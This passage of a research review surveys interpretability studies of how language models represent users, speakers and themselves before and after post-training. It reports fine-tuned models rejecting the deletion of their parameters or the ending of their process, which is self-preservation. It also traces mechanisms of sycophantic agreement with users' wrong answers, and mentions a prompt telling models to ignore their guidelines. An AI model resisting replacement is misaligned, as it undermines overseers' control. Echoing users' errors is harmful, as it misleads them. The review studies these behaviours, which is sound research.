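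Neither Transluce's study nor the Munich study compares a base model with its post-trained version. Their edits are good evidence that finished assistants contain information that changes what they write about their users, but they don't show whether RLHF put it there. Transluce's method could be adapted to test this, because Transluce's *SynthSysPre* provides the prompts as they were before filtering for a particular model, and a base model that cannot reliably answer questions can still complete a half-written infobox.

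## Whether the model keeps the user apart from itself

Suppose a user writes that they are furious because a program has crashed for the third time, and the assistant replies calmly. Even if a probe detects anger in the activations and removing it changes the reply, the network may not represent the anger as the user's. The same doubt applies to Transluce's edits to a user's assumed country.

To keep the user apart from the assistant, the network must at least track whose turn it is, so that its activations on the user's words differ from those on the assistant's. It may also store facts about each, such as the user's anger and the assistant's calm, and apply them to the right one. A playwright does this for two characters without being either of them. A self-model requires information about the network or its assistant character, not just about another speaker.

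### Emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model already trained as an assistant, represents emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They computed each emotion's vector by taking the average activation over its stories and subtracting the average over all the emotions.

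The researchers first tried these vectors on eight messages that would naturally call for a calm or caring reply, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The vectors' values at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with their values at the colon after "Assistant", where the reply begins (r = 0.11). The values at the colon predicted the emotional content of the reply better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). The same vectors reflected the user during the user's turn and the assistant during its own. A network could do this just by tracking turns and overwriting a single record of emotion whenever the speaker changes.

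To find out whether the model represents both parties at once, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each a randomly chosen emotion, for instance an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They then derived four probes for each of the 171 emotions:

| | Activations on the human's words | Activations on the assistant's words |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Current speaker | Other speaker |
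| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Current speaker |

The two current-speaker probes for an emotion pointed in nearly the same direction, and so did the two other-speaker probes. But a current-speaker probe and an other-speaker probe taken from the same words were nearly orthogonal. So while the assistant is talking, the model represents the assistant's sadness and the human's sadness along different directions, and a linear probe can detect one with little interference from the other.

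The direction for the human's sadness during the human's turn is almost the same as the direction for the assistant's sadness during the assistant's turn, so these directions are not specific to the user or the assistant. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names (Person 1 and Person 2).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore represents which of two speakers has an emotion, not just that someone in the conversation is upset, and it does this for any two speakers. A network would also need this ability to predict dialogue in a novel, so it plausibly originates in pretraining, though the measurements come from a single post-trained model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) recovered much of the original arrangement of emotion vectors in a model without any post-training, but did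 not repeat the analyses that involve the assistant.

Sofroniew and colleagues note that the other-speaker probes seem to partly capture how the current speaker might react. This may be another, less interesting explanation for the near-orthogonality. People often answer a frightened person with reassurance, so a probe trained on such answers may have learned to detect reassurance, which would have a different direction from fear. Choosing the two emotions at random only partly solves this problem, because even a melancholy assistant may try to reassure. Dialogues in which one speaker ignores the other's fear would be a better test.

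### Where the network keeps facts about a speaker

If the network kept a constant record of a user's anger, a probe should be able to detect it even when the user goes on to ask several neutral questions about spreadsheet formulas. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a record using dialogues in which an opening passage described a character's emotion. They then used a single classifier to predict which of 15 emotions the character had from the activations on that character's turns. Chance accuracy was 6.7 per cent.

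| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

Despite these figures, the researchers do not claim to have found a lasting record of anyone's emotion. When they ran the classifier over a large collection of natural documents, its values were very low, and the passages with the highest values contained little recognisable emotion. They suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

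They suggest that the network may instead retrieve the emotion when it needs it, through attention. In a transformer, every token $j$ leaves behind a key $\mathbf{k}_j$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_j$, both computed from its activations. A later token $i$ computes a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, compares it with the earlier keys and takes in a weighted mix of the values. Leaving out a scaling factor, this is

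$$\mathbf{o}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_m)}$$

The word "furious" can leave information that has no effect while the assistant discusses spreadsheets but becomes available again when it decides whether to apologise.

Another of their experiments fits this account. Each of 16 short texts described two people feeling different emotions, then referred to both again in the next sentence. At a word that referred to one of them, such as "her", activation of the vector for that person's emotion started low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

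If user models work this way, a probe applied at the end of the user's message could miss a fact that the model retrieves only halfway through its reply. This could also distort a comparison of the model before and after RLHF. If RLHF made the model retrieve a fact earlier, a probe at a fixed position would make the fact look new.

### Beliefs that differ between two parties

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) had earlier reported this kind of separation for beliefs. It used short third-person stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor notices the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" follows.

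Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct's attention heads, the separate units within each layer that carry out attention. They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true from Noor's point of view, and another to predict whether it was true from that of an omniscient "oracle". Probes on many heads were accurate for the oracle. For Noor, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy. Some individual heads contained enough information for a probe to predict both answers at once.

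Steering experiments suggested that Mistral uses this information. Without steering, it answered 95 per cent of questions correctly when the character's belief was true, but only 33 per cent when it was false. When Zhu and colleagues steered along the direction for "true for the character, false for the oracle", accuracy rose to 66 per cent on false beliefs and fell to 85 per cent on true ones. Steering along a random direction left accuracy on false beliefs at 33 per cent, and steering along the direction for the character's belief alone lowered it slightly.

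The "self" in the title refers to the oracle. Zhu and colleagues treat the oracle's point of view as the model's own because the model is given the whole story. But the probe's labels only mark whether a statement is true in the story, so a direction for truth would fit those labels equally well. The stories contain no user or assistant, and the network separates Noor's belief from the actual contents of the pitcher.

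A chat model must keep the user's knowledge separate from its own when it has information the user lacks, for example after reading a file the user has never opened. This separation appears to be fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the representation of the omniscient view as fairly stable, but representations of other people's beliefs as sensitive to changes in the prompt that should not matter. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used stories with two characters, one of whom always knew where an object was. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2's answers about that character still varied with what the other character knew.

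### A role and the person who fills it

Some researchers look for a direction that separates "user" from "assistant" in general. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, wanted one for a practical reason. Developers test assistants on language models that play users, and these simulated users are too patient and cooperative. The researchers took 720 real conversations and had Qwen 3.5 9B Instruct reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. With $h(d,\cdot)$ for the activations at the first token of a reflection on conversation $d$, the role vector is

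$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{role}}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\big(h(d,\text{user})-h(d,\text{assistant})\big)$$

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so most of the effect of its topic cancels out.

Steering along this vector made the model's requests shorter, more casual and less detailed. Their average score for resemblance to real users rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits the researchers tested, such as cooperativeness, had a modest negative cosine similarity with the vector.

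Speaking like a user is different from representing a particular user. With stronger steering, the simulator predicted that a user would abandon a conversation in 67 per cent of cases, up from 48, but it almost never identified the turn at which the real user had left. In simulated maths lessons, steering exaggerated the behaviour the simulator had been told to show and could obscure the individual student's profile. The vector seems to encode a generic way of acting like a user, and a model could have it without any information about the person it is talking to.

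Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model's representation of who is speaking can depend more on how the text sounds than on its label in the chat template.

To isolate the label, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, kept the text identical. They placed the same neutral description in an assistant message, a user message or a system message, and compared the resulting activations in 25 open-weight chat models. With $D_{AU}$ for the distance between the assistant and user versions, and likewise for the other pairs, their measure is

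$$R_A=\frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}$$

A low $R_A$ means that the user and system versions are much closer to each other than to the assistant version. In the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, $R_A$ was already 0.26 after the first layer, so the assistant version was almost four times as far from the other two as they were from each other.

By this measure, 13 of the 25 models marked the assistant's message as special. The researchers then asked each model who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the assistant's place and at most 0.07 otherwise. Seven models could tell their own messages apart in this way, and all seven were among the 13 with the mark. If the two properties were unrelated, that would happen by chance with probability

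$$\binom{13}{7}\Big/\binom{25}{7}\approx 0.004$$

The remaining 12 models may still distinguish the user from the assistant. The test requires the assistant to be the odd one out, so a model that placed all three roles equally far apart would fail even though it distinguished them. The unusual message order in the main experiment may also have affected the results, because the assistant's message came before any user message. Gemma-4-31B failed to recognise its messages in that order but succeeded when they answered a request.

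Li and colleagues also edited the mark in six of the seven models that recognised their own messages. They replaced eight directions per layer with their values from the user version. Every model then answered "you" at most 7 per cent of the time, but could still report the last number in the message. The edits also affected a guessing game whose questions never mentioned authorship. In one message, the writer said it had chosen a secret number, so the model had to work out whether it was the chooser or the guesser. Under one set of instructions, gpt-oss-120b stopped acting as the chooser in all 100 games after the edit. When Qwen3.8-27B answered without written reasoning, the same edit stopped it from claiming authorship but did not change its role in the game, so it must have had another way of working out that role.

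Formatting accounts for part of the result. Qwen's template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. When Li and colleagues removed it, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10, although with written reasoning switched on, the model still identified 63 per cent of its messages as its own. In the two gpt-oss models, recognition persisted under a similar control.

The models were reading a label, since they had not written these texts themselves. Reading it correctly helps them track turns and could support a self-model. Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture lack the mark, which suggests that it comes from a difference in training. Li and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning on tasks in which the model acts as an agent, but they did not compare any model before and after such training.

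### Recognising its own writing

A model that recognises text it really did write, without relying on a label, seems closer to having a self-model. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of this in the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy:

$$H=-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processed its own chat replies, its median next-token entropy was 0.02 nats, which means the next token was practically certain. On web text, the median was 1.74 nats, about the same uncertainty as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

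Because web text and chat replies differ in many ways, the researchers also had Llama and four other chat models answer the same 20 prompts. Llama's entropy was clearly lower on its own answers than on the others', whether the answers were placed in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or outside any template. Each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This gap was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion.

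The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on all five sets of answers, though the comparison is not quite fair because it had written none of them. The base version of OLMo-3 showed no advantage even on its own text. The effect therefore seems to come from post-training, and in OLMo-3 it appeared before the reinforcement learning stage.

G. and Lindsey traced part of it to surprise. A token to which the model gave probability $p$ has a surprise of $S=-\log p$. After adding a single token to a text, they measured how far the entropy moved from $H$:

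$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

A token less surprising than expected lowers the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. The slope of this relationship, $a$, was similar in the base and chat models. The change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected, $\beta$, was strongly negative only under the chat template. Steering along the representation of surprise also changed the entropy. A model's own text contains few tokens that the model finds improbable, so entropy could gradually fall over that text even if the model doesn't represent who wrote it.

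The researchers also tested whether Llama could report that someone else had begun its answer. For example, they asked it to think of a food, inserted "Haggis is" as the start of its reply, and then asked whether the opening had been inserted. Across five topics, it correctly answered "yes" with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. When they replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those from "Describe haggis", leaving the reply unchanged, the probability of a "yes" fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. Surprise did not explain this result, because restoring only the part of the change along the surprise and entropy directions did not affect the verdict.

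G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its reply with an intention stored at the user's words. A simpler reading is that the model checks whether it would probably have given that reply to the request. For example, it would be unlikely to choose haggis if asked to pick a food, but it would be expected to write about haggis if asked to "Describe haggis". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that some models can use their earlier intentions to identify inserted text, but it describes their introspective abilities as highly unreliable.

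### Whose writing the model claims

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can also judge a text outside the conversation in which it was written. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had the model write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. He then asked the model, both as the default assistant and as each character, whether it had written each summary.

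As the default assistant, Llama labelled 85 to 88 per cent of its own summaries as its own, and almost none of those written by people. It did the same for 89 per cent of the librarian's summaries but only 5 per cent of the pirate's, although the same network had written both. It also labelled the base model's summaries as its own about as often as those it had written. Llama evidently recognises text that the assistant might have written, and which network wrote it, or on what occasion, seems to matter little.

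For the default assistant's judgments, G. compared the claim rate with two other quantities. One was the distance between a character's activations and the assistant's. The other was the entropy gap, which is how much more uncertain the assistant is than the character when processing that character's text:

$$\Delta H_p=H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p)-H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

Across the 22 characters, the claim rate correlated at −0.88 with the distance and −0.81 with the gap. The assistant less often claimed the writing of characters that were far from it and whose text was hard for it to predict.

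The characters' judgments were less orderly. As the pirate, the model claimed 97 per cent of the dragon's summaries as its own, but as the dragon it claimed only 30 per cent of the pirate's. For the more distinctive characters, the best guide to whether a character would claim a text was how much more predictable the text was to that character than to the default assistant. G. also tried other characters as the baseline instead of the assistant. The assistant ranked among the top three of 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

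He speculates that the model carries out something like a Bayesian test. For a character $e$ judging a text $x$, this would be

$$\frac{P(\text{me}\mid x)}{P(\text{someone else}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{me})}{P(\text{someone else})}\cdot\frac{q_e(x)}{q_{\text{Asst}}(x)}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives the text in each role. If the pirate is 20 times as likely as the assistant to write a sentence, and the two authors were equally likely beforehand, the pirate should claim it with a probability of 20/21, or 95 per cent. G. did not test whether the network computes this ratio, and it cannot explain the default assistant's own judgments, for which he found no comparable standard.

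### From recognition to a self-model

A language model might recognise its own writing without a model of itself, by registering that a text is familiar or probable. A spam filter trained on one person's emails can recognise that person's style in much the same way. G. and Lindsey cite Wataoka and colleagues' finding that models grading answers favoured predictable text regardless of who wrote it. This explanation fits the cases where Llama claimed a base model's summaries as its own. It also fits the fall in the rate at which the assistant claimed characters' text when that text was hard for the assistant to predict.

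Probability cannot be the whole explanation. Llama assigns very high probability to the Declaration of Independence and famous passages of Shakespeare, yet it almost never claims to have written them. G. and Lindsey also cite a study by Ackerman and Panickssery in which predictability was a poor guide to whether a smaller Llama model claimed authorship. The remaining possibility is that Llama has learned the assistant's style just as it has learned the styles of other authors. It can identify well-known human authors from short samples, and G. found that this ability shared several features with self-recognition, including the layers and token positions involved.

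Even that could count as a minimal self-model if the network's information about the assistant's writing affects the answer. There is some evidence that it does. Steering Llama along an entropy direction reduced the rate at which it labelled summaries as its own from 99 to 5 per cent. But the rate fell equally for its own summaries and for human ones, so the steering may have made Llama less likely to answer "me" in general, without changing its information about who wrote what.

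A stricter test would use summaries by Llama and by another model that are equally probable under Llama and that a style classifier cannot tell apart. If Llama still labeled only its own summaries as self-written, neither probability nor style would explain the result.

Models' statements about themselves are even weaker evidence. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?" Claude Opus 4.8 checked each reply for disclaimers ("I'm just an AI") and for claims of experience ("I feel").

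| | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 5.5% |
| Chat model without its template | 36% | 15% |
| Chat model with its template | 53% | 1% |

Removing the template does not change the chat model's parameters, but it cuts disclaimers from 53 to 36 per cent and makes claims of experience much more common. Post-training affects disclaimers more than the template does. Without a template, the chat models gave disclaimers 24 percentage points more often than the base models.

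In three of the chat models, Maczan found a direction that raised the rate of disclaimers when he added it. Without the template, adding it brought the rate to about its usual level with the template, or higher. The control results were less clear, because in Qwen a random vector of the same size lowered disclaimers by 25 percentage points, more than subtracting the disclaimer direction did.

Maczan concludes that a model's descriptions of itself should not be taken literally. They could still draw on a self-model that the template activates, because the template marks the next words as the assistant's. Without the template, the model may be continuing a story about a machine with feelings.

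It is also unclear what a language model's "I" would refer to. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) define a self-conception as a representation of what "I" refers to, together with judgments about which changes that thing would survive. They fine-tuned five released models, including the chat model Gemma-4-31B-it, on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five self-conceptions. One set trained the model to say that it is its parameters, and another that it is the process currently running. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions.

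After training, models that identified with their parameters rejected a proposal to replace and delete those parameters 45 percentage points more often than before. Models that identified with the running process objected to ending it 52 points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly fell. Almost none of the original models' answers accepted an identical copy as the model itself. That share rose to 70 per cent after training on the parameter view and fell to zero after training on the process view.

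The new self-descriptions affected decisions that the training dialogues never mentioned. Recognising a style of writing would not explain this. Hao and Ho measured choices, not activations, so they have not located a self-model inside the network. They used only supervised fine-tuning, so a model can acquire this kind of behaviour without anyone rewarding it for human approval.

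## What post-training changes inside the model

Hao and Ho's fine-tuning changed their models' choices, but it is unclear what changed inside the models. The training may have built a new representation, or it may have connected an existing one to decisions it had not affected before. It is also unclear whether post-training builds a new representation of the user or connects an existing one to more of the model's decisions.

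### Four kinds of change

The laptop example can make the possibilities exact. Let $z$ be 1 for an expert and −1 for a beginner, and suppose that the activations at some layer are

$$\mathbf{h}=s\,z\,\mathbf{d}+\text{everything else}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction along which the network represents expertise, with length 1, and $s$ is the strength of the signal. If later layers apply weights $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations to choose between the terse reply X and the long reply Y, expertise contributes

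$$s\,z\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

to the log-odds of X. Post-training could create a new representation, so that $s$ rises from zero. It could move the direction $\mathbf{d}$, or make the signal stronger or weaker by changing $s$. It could also leave the representation alone and change $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}$, the link from the representation to the reply.

Suppose that $s$ is 1 and the link is 0.6 in the base model. All else being equal, an expert gets X with odds of $e^{0.6}$, or 1.8 to 1. Doubling the strength raises the odds to 3.3 to 1, and so does doubling the link, so nobody could tell these changes apart from the replies. The direction can even turn without affecting the replies at all, provided that $\mathbf{w}$ turns with it. Measurements inside both models can separate the four:

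| Change | What would show it |
|---|---|
| New representation | Probes trained separately on each model beat a wording baseline only after post-training |
| Moved direction | Separately trained probes succeed on both models, but each does badly on the other model |
| Stronger or weaker signal | One probe works on both models, and the gap between experts and beginners along its direction widens or narrows |
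| New or altered link to behaviour | The gap stays the same, but an equal push along the direction changes the replies by a different amount |

The wording baseline is there to meet Garg's objection to the published probes.

A probe's result also depends on its position in the text. If post-training makes an attention head copy more information about expertise from the user's question to the start of the reply, a probe at the start of the reply will detect a stronger signal, while a probe at the question will detect no change.

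### The heads that carry a stated opinion

The closest published comparison examines a user's stated opinions rather than the user's traits. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models four-choice science questions, once alone and once with a wrong opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept the questions that a model answered correctly without the opinion but incorrectly with it.

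To find the parts of the network responsible, they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it. They then measured how far the answer recovered:

$$\bar\Delta=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

$\Delta$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. $\bar\Delta$ is 0 if copying the head's output makes no difference and 1 if it fully restores the original preference.

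In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's opinion had begun to affect the activations at the end of the prompt by about layer 12, before the answer emerged from layer 17 onwards. A small set of early heads carried the opinion to that position. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer in other words instead of giving its letter. Transplanting an early head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as transplanting the output of a later, answer-retrieving head. The early heads therefore seem to mark which answer the user favours, and the later heads retrieve its content.

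To repeat this on the base model, the researchers had to change the wording. "I believe the answer is (B)" presupposes that "I" is the user and "you" the model, and they point out that models learn this convention in post-training. They therefore used "The answer is (B)" for both models, keeping the chat template for the Instruct model and giving the base model plain text.

| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer retrieval) |
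|---|---|---|
| Average effect in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect in the Instruct model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation across all heads in the group | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of Instruct effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |

The averages cover the ten strongest heads of each kind. Chen, Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training amplified the part of an existing mechanism that carries the opinion and left answer retrieval essentially unchanged.

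The increase from 0.051 to 0.116 probably overstates the change, because the researchers picked the ten early heads for their strength in the Instruct model, and heads picked that way tend to look weaker in another model. The slope of 1.33, which covers all the early heads, would raise an average of 0.051 only to about 0.07. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since effects across all the early heads also varied almost twice as much in the Instruct model (1.33 divided by 0.68).

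The experiment cannot distinguish between heads producing a stronger signal and later layers responding more to the same signal, because copying a head's output and measuring the answer captures only their combined effect.

It is also unclear how much of this concerns a user. The base model's prompt has no user, only an assertion followed by a repetition of some of its words, "The answer is (". The base model might continue with B because it is repeating a pattern. The researchers showed that the opinion heads in the Instruct model are not typical pattern-repeating heads, but they did not run this check on the base model. A more informative test would place the same wrong assertion in the user's turn, in a quoted web page and in a remark by a third person. If post-training amplified the effect of the user's assertion more than that of the other two, it would have changed how the model treats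 its user in particular.

When a user objects without proposing an answer, post-training may add a new mechanism rather than only amplify an existing one. In the Instruct model, "Are you sure?" engaged a largely different set of heads, with only four of the top ten in common, and several of them appeared to suppress the model's original answer. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that base models seldom abandon a correct answer when challenged this way, while post-trained models do. However, Chen, Ying and colleagues did not look for the pushback heads in the base model.

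### Emotions just before the reply

The emotion study described earlier also compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same emotion probes to both models at the colon after "Assistant". The probes' values in the two models correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and at 0.67 on emotionally difficult prompts.

Post-training raised the values for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and lowered those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The shifts were similar on neutral and difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90, but somewhat larger on the difficult ones. They were also larger in later layers, which the researchers link to the emotional tone of the reply the model is about to give.

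In one test prompt, a user wrote that they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The values for "empathetic" and "loving" were high both before and after post-training. Post-training moved the activations away from "elated" and towards "weary", and the reply expressed concern about the user's isolation more directly.

A uniform shift would leave the representation of users unchanged. If post-training added the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ to the activations for every prompt, the difference between any two prompts would stay the same:

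$$(\mathbf{h}_1+\mathbf{c})-(\mathbf{h}_2+\mathbf{c})=\mathbf{h}_1-\mathbf{h}_2$$

If post-training changed only the assistant's default mood, an angry user would be as distinguishable from a calm one as before. The correlation of 0.90 suggests something close to this, but it provides little evidence about how the model represents the user, because the probes' values at the colon mainly reflect the assistant's coming reply. Applying the probes at the end of the user's message would be a better test.

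The method also cannot detect whether post-training rotated a direction. If post-training rotated the direction for anger by 60 degrees, a probe fixed on the original direction would register half the signal (cos 60° = 0.5), even though the signal's strength had not changed. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure such rotation and assumed that the vectors kept their meaning. Their high correlations partly support this assumption. Training separate probes on the base model would test it directly.

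### Features that only the chat model seems to have

Probes can only find what researchers already suspect is there. A crosscoder can search more widely, by learning one list of features that accounts for the activations of two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, ran the same web pages and chats through the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and trained crosscoders on the activations from a middle layer. Leaving out constants, a crosscoder approximates them as

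$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}_j,\qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}_j$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is how active feature $j$ is on the text $x$, and it is the same for both models. Each model has its own vector for the feature. If the base model's vector has a length near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

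Many such features turned out to be artefacts of the training method. The original version of the method penalises the lengths of the vectors so that few features are active at once. For a single feature with activation 1, the penalty in effect subtracts a fixed amount from each length, down to a minimum of zero. If that amount is 0.7 and the true lengths are 1 in the chat model and 0.65 in the base model, the crosscoder records 0.3 and 0, so a feature that post-training only strengthened looks new. A feature can also look new because the crosscoder represents the same concept in the base model with a combination of other features.

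Minder and colleagues checked for both errors by finding the multiple $\beta$ of the chat vector that best fits each model's activations, and then taking the ratio

$$\nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They counted an apparently new feature as false if its ratio exceeded 0.6. They also trained crosscoders with a different rule, which keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and does not penalise length.

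| Models compared | Apparently new features, original method | Of these, false | Apparently new features, revised method | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

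A few of the 134 features in Gemma concern the user's message. One responds when the user states something false, and another when the user has left out information. These could help an assistant decide whether to correct the user or ask a question, but they don't describe what kind of person the user is. Minder and colleagues report no chat-only feature for a user's age, expertise or mood.

Some features suggest that post-training establishes the participants' roles in a conversation. One feature, which responds to questions about personal experiences, reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" About 40 per cent of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template tokens. When the researchers replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at those tokens alone, they recovered at least as much of the chat model's behaviour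 as they did with the more chat-specific half of the features they were comparing.

The absence of features for kinds of user is weak evidence that post-training creates none. The crosscoder covers one layer of a small model, and its features do not fully reproduce the activations. Adding all the features to the base model's activations closed 59 per cent of the gap to the chat model's next-token predictions over full replies. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reproduce contained at least as much information about the difference between the two models, so features for kinds of user could be there.

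Crosscoders also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different text, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. For example, post-training could make a base model's feature for "beginner" respond specifically when the user is a beginner, and the crosscoder might classify that feature as new or miss the change.

### A partisan direction that loses its effect

Any method that looks only for new features would have difficulty finding a weaker link. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) studied something similar for political content in Llama 3.1 8B. The study does not concern users, but it shows how a model could retain information while using it less.

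Tam took a direction from a probe trained to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress by their tweets. Tam then measured where 84 prompts, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", fell along that direction in the base and Instruct versions of Llama. The values had a standard deviation of 0.235 in the base model and 0.07 in the Instruct model. The base model also tended to continue the prompts in a partisan voice, while the Instruct model listed several perspectives.

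Tam next steered both models by equal amounts along individual features connected with partisan rhetoric. When steered along a feature for attacks on Joe Biden, the base model continued a sentence about federal diversity programmes by calling them "a joke". The Instruct model, steered the same way, described what the programmes were designed to do. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

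Of the four changes, this would be a weaker signal combined with a weaker link. The steering results are good evidence for the weaker link, at least for these features, but "cut" is too strong a word for it. Pushes along single features moved the partisan score by at most 1.5 points, compared with 12 for the strongest push along the full direction. Earlier work had also changed the Instruct model's political statements by steering along the full direction.

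The evidence for a weaker signal is less secure because Tam used a probe trained only on the Instruct model. As Tam notes, the base model's values along that direction may not represent partisanship, so post-training may have moved the direction here too. Tam also observes that steering shifts the partisan score equally in both models, but this doesn't rule out a moved direction, since adding the same vector must change the score by the same amount in any network.

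A model's representation of its user could follow the same pattern. If developers trained a chat model to give everyone the same political answer, its activations might still distinguish conservative users from liberal ones even though its replies did not. A probe would then detect no change, and only steering would reveal one. However, none of Tam's prompts described a user, so this is only an analogy.

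### One stage at a time

These comparisons of base and chat models all treat post-training as a single step. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces how the open model OLMo 2 1B describes itself across the stages of post-training, using the copies its developers released after each stage. The final version had also undergone reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers.

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
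|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have" | 0.13% | 24.6% | 23.1% | 21.3% |
| Continuations in which the model refers to itself as an AI | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Claims of an inner life when asked directly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denials when asked directly | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |

SFT made "feelings" almost 200 times as likely, while DPO barely changed its probability. Before SFT, the model gave "access" a probability of 96 per cent, probably because people often write that they don't have access to something. SFT lowered this to 24 per cent. DPO did, however, halve how often the model claimed an inner life when asked directly.

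These stages seem to have changed how the model responds in the assistant's turn more than how it describes itself in general. When Šekrst removed the chat template from the final version, claims of an inner life rose from 8 to 32 per cent, close to the base model's 30 per cent, and references to itself as an AI fell from 34 to 5 per cent. With the template in place, the final model claimed consciousness in 19 of 25 replies when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, compared with 3 of 25 after SFT alone.

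One of Šekrst's measures compared sentences about the speaker, such as "I feel anxious today", with matched sentences about others, such as "You feel anxious today". The base model gave the sentences about the speaker a slightly higher average log-probability, by 0.15. The difference reversed to −0.36 after SFT and was −0.21 after DPO. Post-training might direct talk of feelings away from the assistant and towards the user, but there were only ten sets of sentences, and the matched ones also concerned animals and a rock. Šekrst considered whether the wording of the training data explained the reversal and reached no conclusion.

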